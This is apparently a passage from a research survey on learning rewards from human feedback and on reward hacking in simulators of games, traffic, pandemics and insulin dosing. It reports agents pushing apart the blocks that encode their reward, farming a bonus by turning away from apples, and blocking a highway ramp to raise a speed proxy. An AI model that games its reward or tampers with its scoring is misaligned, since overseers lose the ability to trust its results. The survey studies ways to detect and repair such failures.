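In most simulators, the agent can't touch the channel that delivers its reward. A real machine has to compute and store its reward somewhere, and a capable agent might find a way to interfere with that process. The *dangerous blocks* version of the game makes this possible by putting the channel inside the arena as two red blocks.

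The reward is 0 when the blocks are about a metre apart, and each extra metre adds 1. To send the agent a reward of 1 for eating an apple, the game moves one block a metre further from the other. If the agent bumps into that block, the game puts it back at the next step, but if the agent moves the other block, every later reward in the episode is wrong.

The standard agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as it could. This kept its reward permanently high and masked the signal from the apples, so it barely did the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they are hard to avoid.

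However, the ReQueST agent's reward came from a reward model that scored predicted images, not through the blocks. Contractors had given the lowest possible score to any moment when the agent was close to a block, so pushing the blocks apart would have gained the agent nothing. The experiment therefore shows that people can teach an agent to keep away from a mechanism they recognise, but not whether the agent would leave alone something that did raise its score. Another part of the experiment addressed that question, with a discouraging result.

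### Instructed and revealed objectives

The contractors did not decide what the agent should value. Their instructions gave the height to sketch in each situation.

| What the video shows | Height to sketch |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| The agent moving closer still | 7.5 |
| The agent very close to an apple | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a red block | −10, even if an apple is near |
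| A picture too blurry to understand | 0 |

This rule rewards being near an apple, so the best policy under it is to walk up to one and stand there. To make the agent eat, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus in code. They rescaled the sketches to run from −1 to 1, then gave the agent 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. That happens when the agent eats an apple, which then vanishes from view. It also happens when the agent walks up to an apple and turns sharply away. The agent sometimes did this repeatedly, collecting the bonus each time without eating.

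The researchers also corrected the contractors' sketches. They trained a small reward model on them, checked the sketches it fitted worst, fixed any errors and repeated the process until they found no more. They then chose the final reward model's settings by running agents in the real game, because accuracy on held-out sketches predicted agents' performance poorly. They acknowledge that this method could not be used in a real application. Running many half-finished agents in a dangerous environment would risk the harm that ReQueST is meant to prevent.

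Feedback can convey an *instructed objective*, which the researcher writes down and the rater applies, or a *revealed objective*, which the researcher infers from choices people make by their own standards. The apple experiment had an instructed objective, and so did most of Christiano and colleagues' experiments. They told raters in an instruction sheet that a one-legged robot should above all move to the right, with its height as a tie-breaker. The sheet had two entries for Enduro, one for favouring overtaking and the other for favouring staying level with other cars. A rater could give opposite answers about the same clip depending on which entry applied, and neither answer would reveal what the rater wanted.

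Experiments with instructed objectives are still useful because they test whether an agent can learn the goal a person has in mind when that person watches blurry videos and gives feedback with a mouse. A simulated user can't test that. But the researchers have settled every hard question about the objective in advance. When an apple lies near the edge, someone has to decide how much risk it is worth, and here the researchers instructed people that no apple was worth any. People who judge Minecraft agents on tasks without a score have to make more of these decisions themselves.

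### Three assumptions and a porcelain cup

One of the three assumptions Rahtz and colleagues list for their method is that people can supply enough safe exploration. They needed 160 hours for an arena containing three apples, and they say it is hard to know how many a real task such as loading a dishwasher would take. They could divide the work among 20 people because almost anyone can walk around a simulated arena, but few people can fly a helicopter. Those pilots would also need to record aerobatic manoeuvres, because ordinary flying doesn't show how a helicopter behaves in a loop.

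They also assume, to some extent, that an agent passes through recognizable warning states before it reaches danger. In the cliff game, contractors mark the area near the edge as bad, and the agent learns to turn back before it reaches the drop. Their counterexample is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is no warning state between a firm grip, which is safe, and an open one, which breaks the cup.

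They suggest two ways round this. Engineers could record the robot dropping plastic cups and hope the learned simulator generalises to porcelain. Or, if people rewarded the agent for carrying the cup with its grippers closed, it might stick so closely to that behaviour that it never needs to learn what happens when the grippers open. They warn that the second approach won't always work. In the blocks game, for example, the blocks stand between the agent and the apples, so the agent has to know the blocks are dangerous.

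Many medical errors are more like the cup than the cliff. A misplaced decimal point can make a dose ten times too large, and there may be no slightly wrong dose first to serve as a warning. The plastic cup is also limited, because it can show how a cup falls but not how porcelain breaks.

The remaining assumption, that people can recognise danger, depended mostly on picture quality in the arena. Apples flickered in and out of view in the imaginary clips, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. An edge and a red block are very obvious dangers, but contractors often couldn't see what was happening, so they had to follow a rule for blurry frames.

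### Preferences with reasons

Kazantzidis and colleagues developed DROPJ, a successor to ReQueST. In Car Racing, ReQueST's search for informative clips took more than three minutes per 50-step clip. For ReQueST's best model, the user would have spent about four hours waiting. DROPJ instead has a person drive in the learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes driving well and sometimes going off the road on purpose, and takes clips from those drives.

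In DROPJ, the person also gives reasons. They say whether each clip in a pair is safe, and compare the two only if both are. The answer becomes a target for the reward model. If only one clip is safe, the target probability of preferring it is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers one because, for example, the car covers more ground, the target is 0.75.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this puts safety first. For the model to predict a preference with probability p, the difference between the two clips' total rewards must be

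ln[p / (1 − p)].

The difference is about 1.1 for p = 0.75 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Training on an ordinary preference therefore moves the difference between the two clips towards a fixed value, while training on a safety preference keeps increasing it for as long as training continues.

In ordinary Car Racing with 500 answers, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without reasons. It slowed down for bends where the others sometimes ran wide or spun. It also scored significantly lower than the best of them, so the safer driving was also slower. Giving reasons added little work, since 500 answers took 66 minutes with them and about an hour without.

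DROPJ's questions in this game don't cover which of two unsafe clips is worse. DROPJ records the pair as a tie, so a car that touches the kerb counts as no better than one that drives deep into the grass.

The reward model may also have learned something simpler than "stay on the road". The car still drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They think the model had learned to seek grey and avoid green. The road was grey and the grass was green in every clip, so the labeller's answers fitted both rules equally well.

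### Choosing which accidents to avoid

Kazantzidis and colleagues also built a harder game, Obstacle Car Racing, which adds potholes that slow the car and other cars it can hit. The labeller names the most serious problem in a pair of clips (a collision, a pothole or driving on the grass) and then picks the better clip. Each problem has its own target probability, or weight. Lowering one weight by a few hundredths changed which accidents the car avoided.

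| Obstacles in the game | Weight lowered from 1 | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | Potholes, to 0.95 | Almost never left the road, but hit more potholes |
| Potholes | Grass, to 0.95 | Hit almost no potholes, but drove on the grass more |
| Potholes and cars | Potholes and cars, to 0.98 | Kept almost entirely off the grass, but hit more potholes and cars |
| Potholes and cars | Grass, to 0.98 | Hit no cars and very few potholes, but drove on the grass more |
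| Potholes and cars | Cars, to 0.98 | Kept off the grass, but hit more cars and slightly more potholes |

The last row shows a side effect. The weight for potholes hadn't changed, but collisions often knocked the car into them. Kazantzidis and colleagues advise caution with the weights when one kind of accident can cause another, as often happens on real roads.

The researchers set the weights, so these trade-offs reflect their choices and not the labeller's. One advantage is that a regulator could read and question these numbers. But the labeller never says how many potholes are worth one collision, so DROPJ could not detect whether people disagree about that.

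The paper says its experiments used real users, but it mentions only two labellers and doesn't say how many there were in total. One gave the answers used for the main results. The other, who understood the instructions equally well, answered the same 600 DROPJ queries for ordinary Car Racing.

| | At least one clip unsafe | Both clips safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers answered and agreed | 287 | 75 |
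| Both answered and disagreed | 6 | 22 |
| Only one answered | 32 | 6 |
| Total | 325 | 103 |

Both labellers skipped the other 172 pairs. Kazantzidis and colleagues calculate disagreement rates of 2% for pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% for the rest, leaving out skipped answers. Counting pairs that only one labeller skipped as disagreements raises the rates to 12% and 27%. In 35% of the 600 pairs, at least one labeller gave no answer.

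Some of the skipped clips were too distorted to judge. Others were borderline, such as one of a car that drifted towards the grass and quickly corrected course. The borderline clips matter because they show where a person draws the line between safe and unsafe, but they were the most likely to be missing from the data.

Even so, a difference between the two labellers affected the driving. The second labeller mostly treated driving along the edge of the road as safe, while the first either called it unsafe or skipped it. Both cars stayed off the grass, but the one trained on the second labeller's answers approached the edge slightly more often. It had learned that labeller's tolerance for risk, which the instructions didn't specify. The experiment shows that such differences can affect behaviour, but two labellers are too few to show how widely people vary.

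### One question or several

Another way to find out what people think about safety is to ask about it separately. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) collected human feedback on simulated driving through an intersection and around a U-turn. For each pair of clips, people said which car did the task better, whether each car drove safely, and which clip they preferred overall, taking both into account. The researchers asked each kind of question in a separate session and reshuffled the clips so that one answer wouldn't influence another.

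Their method, PreSa, uses the separate answers and trains the policy directly, without a reward model. It makes the actions in preferred clips more likely, while requiring the policy to favour safe clips over unsafe ones. They compared it with a policy trained only on the overall preferences, and with Safe RLHF, a method for language models that they adapted to driving. Safe RLHF learns a reward and a cost before it trains the policy. People then judged the drives without knowing which method had produced each one.

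| Task | Safe drives, PreSa | Safe drives, overall preferences | Safe drives, Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| U-turn | 83% | 73% | 55% |

PreSa was also the best at completing the task. But the tests used ten drives from each of three training runs, so the gap between 87% and 80% is two drives out of 30. A car that drives unsafely about one time in seven is also far from ready for public roads.

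The overall preferences are the most interesting part of this experiment because they require a person to weigh speed against danger, which none of the separate questions does. PreSa's designers set that balance themselves, by choosing a number that controls how closely the policy must agree with the safety labels. In a simulated task with a rolling ball, raising this number from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the average cost from almost twice the limit to about a tenth of it, but also nearly halved the reward.

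The policy trained on overall preferences drove less safely. This may be because the raters were willing to accept more risk in exchange for speed, in which case the policy did what they wanted. Or the method may have learned their wishes badly, since a single answer contains less information than several. The safety scores alone can't show which explanation is right. The experimenters would also have to ask the raters how much risk they would accept and compare the policy with their answers.

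### Reasons from a menu

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tested reward learning on a simulated robot that had to cross rough ground and reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Human annotators compared 350 pairs of routes and tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model had to predict the tags as well as the choices, which was meant to make it base its rewards on what the annotators cared about.

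They also tried a smoothing penalty, which discourages rewards that are very large or change abruptly from step to step. Three annotators then compared the resulting routes without knowing which policy had produced each one. These results use the larger of the two weights they tried for the learned reward.

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal without a collision | Chosen in blind comparisons |
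|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 65% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Preferences and smoothing | 82% | 82% |
| Preferences, reasons and smoothing | 73% | 80% |

Without smoothing, reasons helped a great deal in the blind comparisons. With smoothing, adding reasons made little difference to the annotators' choices and lowered the success rate, although the robot kept further from obstacles. With the smaller weight, however, combining reasons and smoothing gave the highest success rate. The experiment gives some support to collecting reasons, but the smoothing penalty did at least as well by most measures and needed no extra human work.

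The people in this study could only influence how the robot travelled, because what counted as success was already defined. Nayak and colleagues added the learned reward to a written one that already favoured reaching the goal and penalised collisions and going too near obstacles. A robot trained on the written reward alone succeeded 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than the one that also used plain preferences.

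In both this study and DROPJ, raters choose their reasons from a list. That makes the answers easy to learn from, but it assumes the researchers have thought of every reason that matters. Someone who dislikes a route because it crosses a bird's nesting site can only call it unsafe or give no reason.

### Human error when nobody can get hurt

People get bored giving feedback. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous, and found that some contractors stood idle or walked in straight lines during recordings. During one round of feedback, lag in the software gave people mild motion sickness. Boredom could be a greater problem in a high-stakes setting, since a system that is nearly safe produces hours of uneventful clips, and a tired rater may miss a rare clip of unsafe behavior.

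A small share of missed dangers can do a lot of damage. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' tests with corrupted answers, DROPJ partly withstood error rates of up to 10% on unsafe clips but broke down above 15%. It was much more robust to mistakes about which of two safe clips was preferable, even when 60% of those answers were wrong. In Gong and colleagues' rolling-ball task, flipping 30% of the safety labels raised the cost from well below the limit to about 1.5 times the limit. Both experiments flipped answers at random. Tired people probably make mistakes in clusters, and people who misunderstand a danger make the same mistake every time, which would be harder to average out.

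The effort needed to collect human feedback also depends on who can give it. In the apple game, the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, so judging took little time, and people spent most of their time exploring. Anyone could do either job after reading a page of instructions. A hospital would need doctors for both, and they would have to agree on the instructions.

None of the raters had anything to lose. A contractor who sketched a fall as a success harmed nobody, and a labeller who tolerated driving near the grass would never ride in the car. When people judge something that could injure a patient, they may become more cautious, or they may disagree more because a careful decision then has drawbacks for someone else. Experiments with games can't show which of these would happen.

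The methods for catching mistakes also rely on the task having a known rule. Rahtz and colleagues looked for errors among the sketches that their model fitted worst. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried a similar check, in which several reward models predict each answer. If the labeller's answer differs too much from the predictions, the software flags it for the labeller to reconsider. In preliminary tests, this easily caught oversights. The check works for a car on the grass, because a labeller who calls it safe has made a mistake. But if most people would divert the train in the trolley problem and one person would not, that person would have to reconsider an answer that accurately stated their view.

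## Simulators of traffic, epidemics and insulin treatment

Mistakes in setting lockdown rules or insulin doses can kill people, and a good decision has to balance several goals, whereas a car that drives on the grass in a video game harms nobody and clearly should stay on the road. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied reward hacking in high-stakes decisions by training agents on slightly wrong rewards in existing simulators of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment.

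Other researchers have since used the same three simulators to test ways of preventing or repairing such mistakes. The tasks are much more lifelike than grids and racing games, but researchers define success differently. In the insulin task, some judge the agent by the patient's health and others by the cost of treatment.

### What the agents see and do

| | Highway merging | Pandemic restrictions | Insulin dosing |
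|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Position and speed of its own cars and of the cars just ahead and behind | Test results, but not the true number of infections | The last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses |
| What it does | Sets the acceleration of its cars | Raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions each day, on a five-level scale | Chooses a dose of insulin every five minutes |
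| True reward in Pan and colleagues' version | Short commutes and little acceleration | A balance of public health, the economy and political cost | A low expected cost of insulin and hospital visits |

In the traffic simulator, a formula controls most of the cars. They behave roughly as they would with human drivers, going as fast as they can but slowing down when the car in front is close. The agent controls the rest. The pandemic simulator models how an infection spreads through a population based on Austin, Texas. The insulin simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Its simulated patient has type 1 diabetes, eats meals and wears a glucose monitor that gives slightly inaccurate readings.

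### Nine flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards, two of them for the Atari game Riverraid. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for acceleration, which adds to carbon emissions. In an *ontological* mistake, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a mistake of *scope*, the proxy measures the right quantity in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

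They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Depending on the task, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of mistake | Did larger agents earn less true reward? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
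| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
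| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, and the agent's behavior changed at the same point. The four proxies that showed no decline with size may still be unsafe, because size is only one source of ability. When Pan and colleagues trained the Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

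### Cars that stop on the ramp

The clearest case is the proxy that replaces commute time with average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges, the others have to make room, and every car averages 20 metres per second and takes 50 seconds.

If the car stops on the ramp instead, the other 19 can travel at 25 metres per second. The average speed of all 20 cars rises to 23.75 metres per second, even though one isn't moving. The 19 drivers save ten seconds each, but once the stopped car has waited an hour, the average journey time is at least 218 seconds and still rising.

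These numbers are illustrative, but the simulated agents behaved the same way. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway and slowed traffic slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which earned more proxy reward but made the average commute much longer.

Testing only the smaller agents would have shown acceptable driving and no sign of the coming change. Checking the proxy's correlation with the true reward wouldn't have reliably warned of it either, because Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tasks, including several where the agent hacked the reward.

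They therefore tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward. Their detectors compare a new agent's choices with a trusted agent's in the same situations, and give the new agent a higher score the more the choices differ. One detector scored a bad agent above an acceptable one 89% of the time on a traffic task, but only 45% of the time on the pandemic task, which is worse than chance. Another did so 88% of the time on the pandemic task and 57% on a different traffic task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 agents, but no detector worked well on every task.

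### A definition based on a reference policy

If a programmer accidentally rewards crashes, the agent will crash, but most people would call that a bug and not reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition that separates the two by using a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, to decide whether a reward counts as a proxy.

The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Average speed meets the correlation requirement because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely. When the agent does, higher speeds no longer mean shorter commutes, and the agent does worse than the human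 drivers.

The definition also covers rewards learned from feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the variance in the true reward, the model's correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9. An agent could still hack such a model by reaching states the reference policy doesn't.

With the reference policy as the threshold, an agent can avoid reward hacking in this sense and still perform poorly. The reference policy for the pandemic task imitates a mixture of handwritten strategies and those of real governments. It scores −12.3, so an agent that scored −12 would not count as reward hacking, even though an agent trained on the true reward scores −2.7.

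### Limiting where the agent goes

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to let the agent improve on the reference policy but keep it in situations where the proxy is still informative. Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, and let p be the agent's gain in proxy reward over that policy, in standard deviations. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

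[p − √((1 − r²) × D)] / r.

Suppose r is 0.8. An agent with p = 0.9 and D = 1 is certain to improve on the reference policy by at least 0.375. If further training raises p to 1.1 but D to 4, the bound falls to −0.125. The agent now earns more proxy reward but might be worse than the reference policy.

Developers of language models usually penalise differences between the model's actions and those of a reference policy. In the insulin task, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step takes almost the same actions, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in visited states detects this because the reference policy rarely lets glucose go that far.

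Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in a very broad class of penalties based only on actions, none can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Whether a penalty is based only on actions makes no difference for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because its answer doesn't affect the next prompt. It will matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

They also prefer chi-squared divergence to the usual KL divergence because it penalises rare behaviour more heavily. If an agent spends half its time in a state that the reference policy visits 1% of the time, the chi-squared divergence is about 24 and the KL divergence is about 1.6. If the reference policy visits that state only 0.01% of the time, they rise to about 2,500 and 3.9.

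These divergences are impossible to calculate exactly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate them with a classifier that learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy. For each method, the table gives the median true reward over five training runs with the best penalty weight. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
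|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

In the insulin task, penalising actions prevented disaster but left the agent no better than the reference policy. Penalising both states and actions recovered about 86% of the possible improvement, but only about 11% in the pandemic task, where the proxy leaves out one of the things that matter.

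Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that reward hacking would happen when there was no penalty. This was sensible for comparing remedies, but it means the results don't show how often reward hacking happens. A more serious problem is that they used the true reward to find the best penalty weight. In the traffic task, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave a score of −1.2 thousand at the best weight and −54 thousand at a quarter of that weight. A designer who didn't know the true reward could easily choose the wrong weight.

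### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has the required correlation with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They show that, in the same units as before, the worst-case gain over the reference policy is

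r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²).

For the agent with r = 0.8, p = 0.9 and D = 1, this gives 0.46, a better guarantee than the earlier 0.375. The new guarantee holds only if the designer has the right value for r. If the correlation is really 0.3, the same agent could end up 0.15 below the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues used correlations of 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin, choosing the values that gave the best worst-case results. This method doesn't require the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value and that a worst case is hard to interpret when the real correlation is unknown.

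Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case scores than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and stayed competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case scores are partly expected, since the agents trained on the quantity that the test measures. More usefully, Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had undertrained its classifier, so its agents still visited some states that the reference policy never reached. Training the classifier for longer reduced these visits.

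A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This version shows which features an agent is most vulnerable to, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature the designers had left out. Liu and colleagues didn't use it for insulin because the simulator offers many measures of a patient's health, and they say that choosing a suitable combination takes medical knowledge.

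### Repairing a reward with comparisons

None of these methods changes the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that staying close to a reference policy works well only if that policy is already good. With a poor one, a strong penalty keeps the agent poor, and a weak penalty lets it exploit the proxy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the handwritten proxy and uses feedback to learn a correction g:

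repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

PBRR trains an agent on the current reward and collects trajectories from both the agent and a reference policy. A rater compares one trajectory from each, a neural network updates g to fit the rater's answers, and the cycle repeats. The reference policy is there to provide a contrast, so it doesn't need to be good. For example, comparing a trajectory where cars wait on the ramp with one where they merge reveals the proxy's mistake.

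In the example with 20 cars, the proxy gives 23.75 to stopping and 20 to merging, but the rater prefers merging. The network could fit this preference by raising the score for merging or lowering the score for stopping by more than 3.75. PBRR favours lowering the score for stopping, because its training objective penalises corrections to the preferred trajectory. When the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the objective penalises changes to either trajectory. This suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think happens in most known cases of reward hacking. Both penalties fade over time in case this assumption is wrong.

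They compared PBRR with learning a reward from scratch by RLHF, and with other ways of using or correcting the proxy. After two rounds of correction, PBRR did much better than every alternative in the pandemic and insulin tasks and in a version of the tomato grid, but in traffic it only matched RLHF. With more feedback, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in every task, even when the reference policy was random. It was also more stable in most tasks, while the other methods sometimes got worse with more feedback.

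These are averages of only three training runs, but the control experiments make the explanation convincing. PBRR did worse with an ordinary preference objective, and most of the other methods were still less efficient than PBRR when they used its objective. Both the comparisons with the reference policy and the restrained corrections therefore seem to matter.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new agents on the finished rewards, the test that exposed faults in McKinney and colleagues' learned rewards. The new agents did reliably well. Training for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated. The agent had probably found ways to score well that had never come up in a comparison. Stopping earlier would have avoided the decline, but the researchers could detect it only because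 they had the true reward.

### Two true rewards for each simulator

PBRR needs to retrain an agent and collect new trajectories in every round, which could be slow or dangerous outside a simulator. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which avoids this. In EARS, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of features that might matter. For a pandemic, these could include the number of critically ill people and the severity of restrictions.

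EARS then generates pairs of outcomes by choosing totals for these features, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. A labeller picks the better one, and EARS learns a weight for each feature from these choices. Like ReQueST, it collects feedback on imaginary behaviour, but it describes that behaviour in a few numbers instead of a video and doesn't check that it is physically possible.

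Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on two true rewards for each of the three simulators. They measured how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). In one experiment, a language model labelled the pairs using descriptions that a careful person might write. EARS scored 0.85 on the insulin reward based mainly on health and 0.89 on the one based on cost. Rewards that a language model wrote directly from the same descriptions scored 0.27 and 0.79. On one of the traffic rewards, EARS scored about zero, which was worse than this simpler approach.

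In another experiment, the labels were based on the true reward. Because that reward can't score imaginary outcomes, the researchers first fitted a model to its ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for the test. The labels therefore contained information about the right answers, which makes the good results less impressive.

They also didn't train any agents on the rewards, because this would have taken too much computing. The 500 trajectories probably include few attempts to exploit a faulty reward, because they came from agents trained on the true one. In Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, a reward ranked existing behaviour almost perfectly, but an agent trained on it missed the patient's mouth.

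### Health and cost change places

The two insulin rewards in EARS reflect a disagreement among the earlier studies. Pan and colleagues trained their agent to reduce the patient's health risk but judged it by the expected cost of treatment. They priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. Larger agents made treatment safer but used so much insulin that it cost more overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment, arguing that a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest plan. However, their summary of the tasks gives the objective as minimising health risk.

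Laidlaw and colleagues did the opposite, training the agent to reduce costs and judging it by the patient's health. Liu and colleagues' experiments and the tests of PBRR also use this version.

| Study | Agent trained to reduce | Agent judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Health risk | Cost |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Cost | Health risk |
| PBRR | Cost, then a repaired reward | Health risk |
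| Liu and colleagues | Cost | Health risk |
| EARS | No agent trained | Not applicable (rewards compared with both) |

An agent that improved a patient's health at high cost would therefore count as a failure in the first study but could count as a success in the next three.

The formulas in the EARS paper show how far apart the two objectives are. For a glucose reading b and an insulin dose u, the score at each five-minute step is

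health-based reward = −10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]² − 10 × u

cost-based reward = −0.32 × u − 0.128 if b is below 70.

The figure of 0.128 is based on the assumption that a patient whose blood sugar is low all year makes ten emergency visits. If the patient dies, both formulas give −10 trillion instead. The next table shows the scores for one step in which the patient survives and receives no insulin.

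| Glucose reading (mg/dL) | Health-based reward | Cost-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (low) | −37.7 | −0.13 |
| 140 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 300 (very high) | −30.1 | 0 |

Under the cost-based reward, a patient's glucose can stay at 300 for weeks without affecting the score, while the insulin that would lower it costs money. If the scores are in dollars, the formula sets the cost of a death at $10 trillion, five minutes of low blood sugar at 13 cents, and any harm from high blood sugar short of death at zero. Pan and colleagues' concern about patients who can't afford insulin is reasonable, but few such patients would accept those valuations.

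The pandemic task has a similar problem. Larger agents imposed restrictions early when trained on the proxy that omits political cost, and this kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because the public may not accept restrictions before there are clear signs of infection. The EARS paper's version of the true reward subtracts 10 points for raising restrictions by one level when nobody is infected and 0.1 points for each day that 1% of the population is critically ill, so one early tightening counts as much as 100 such days.

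Some politicians might agree that early restrictions are a mistake, but many epidemiologists wouldn't. The second pandemic reward in EARS leaves out the political penalty, so early restrictions no longer count as a mistake. For traffic, the second reward is the average speed of all the cars, the same proxy that the earlier agents were trained on when they learned to block the ramp. Neither traffic reward includes commute time.

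Using two targets is a good way to test whether a method can learn different objectives. If EARS could learn only the health-based reward, its success might reflect medical assumptions already built into language models. But a high score on both targets doesn't show which one a hospital should use.

### Simulated harm and calculated labels

The decisions in these simulators would be high-stakes in real life, and unlike the penalties in Car Racing, their effects build up over time. But the agents can make any number of fatal mistakes while they learn. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each insulin agent for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, which is about 475 years of treatment at five minutes per step. The results can show whether the finished agent is harmful, but not whether anyone could train it safely on patients.

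The failures are also easy to find once someone has the right score. An agent that blocks the ramp tends to do so in every episode. Pan and colleagues evaluated each agent on 5 to 32 episodes, which is enough to catch a failure this frequent but not a rare one.

In the PBRR experiments, a formula also replaced the rater. It compared whole trajectories by their total true reward, with some random errors. An insulin trajectory has 5,760 steps, or 20 days of readings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole trajectories because earlier research had found that people don't judge short clips by adding up their rewards. But assuming that people add up rewards over whole trajectories is also unrealistic, because a doctor comparing two 20-day records might concentrate on the worst night instead of the total.

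They defend the formula by saying that collecting enough expert labels would be "prohibitively costly". That is probably true for a research project that compares many methods over repeated training runs. A known true reward also lets researchers measure reward hacking. Without one, Laidlaw and colleagues could not have shown that the unrestrained insulin agent scored eight times worse than the reference policy, and nobody would have noticed PBRR's decline under longer training.

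A clinic using PBRR would have to pay experts for those labels, because their judgements would be its only source of information about the true reward. Language models could provide cheaper labels, as in EARS, but even the realistic descriptions in that study came from a language model that had seen a summary of the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say a study with experts is still needed to find out whether people can make sense of imaginary outcomes.

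A formula's labels are also always consistent with each other, but a doctor and an uninsured patient might label the same pair of treatments differently because they weigh health and cost differently. In these studies, that conflict appears only as a difference between one paper's true reward and another's. If PBRR received labels from both people, it would have to fit a single correction to their conflicting answers, and none of its tests show what the agent would then do.

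## Tasks with no written reward and raters who disagree

Researchers using the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators could always score an agent with a formula, even if they disagreed about which one to use. The 2021 and 2022 BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions had no such formula. The organisers described four tasks in the video game Minecraft in a few sentences each, and teams built agents to do them. People then watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the better one.

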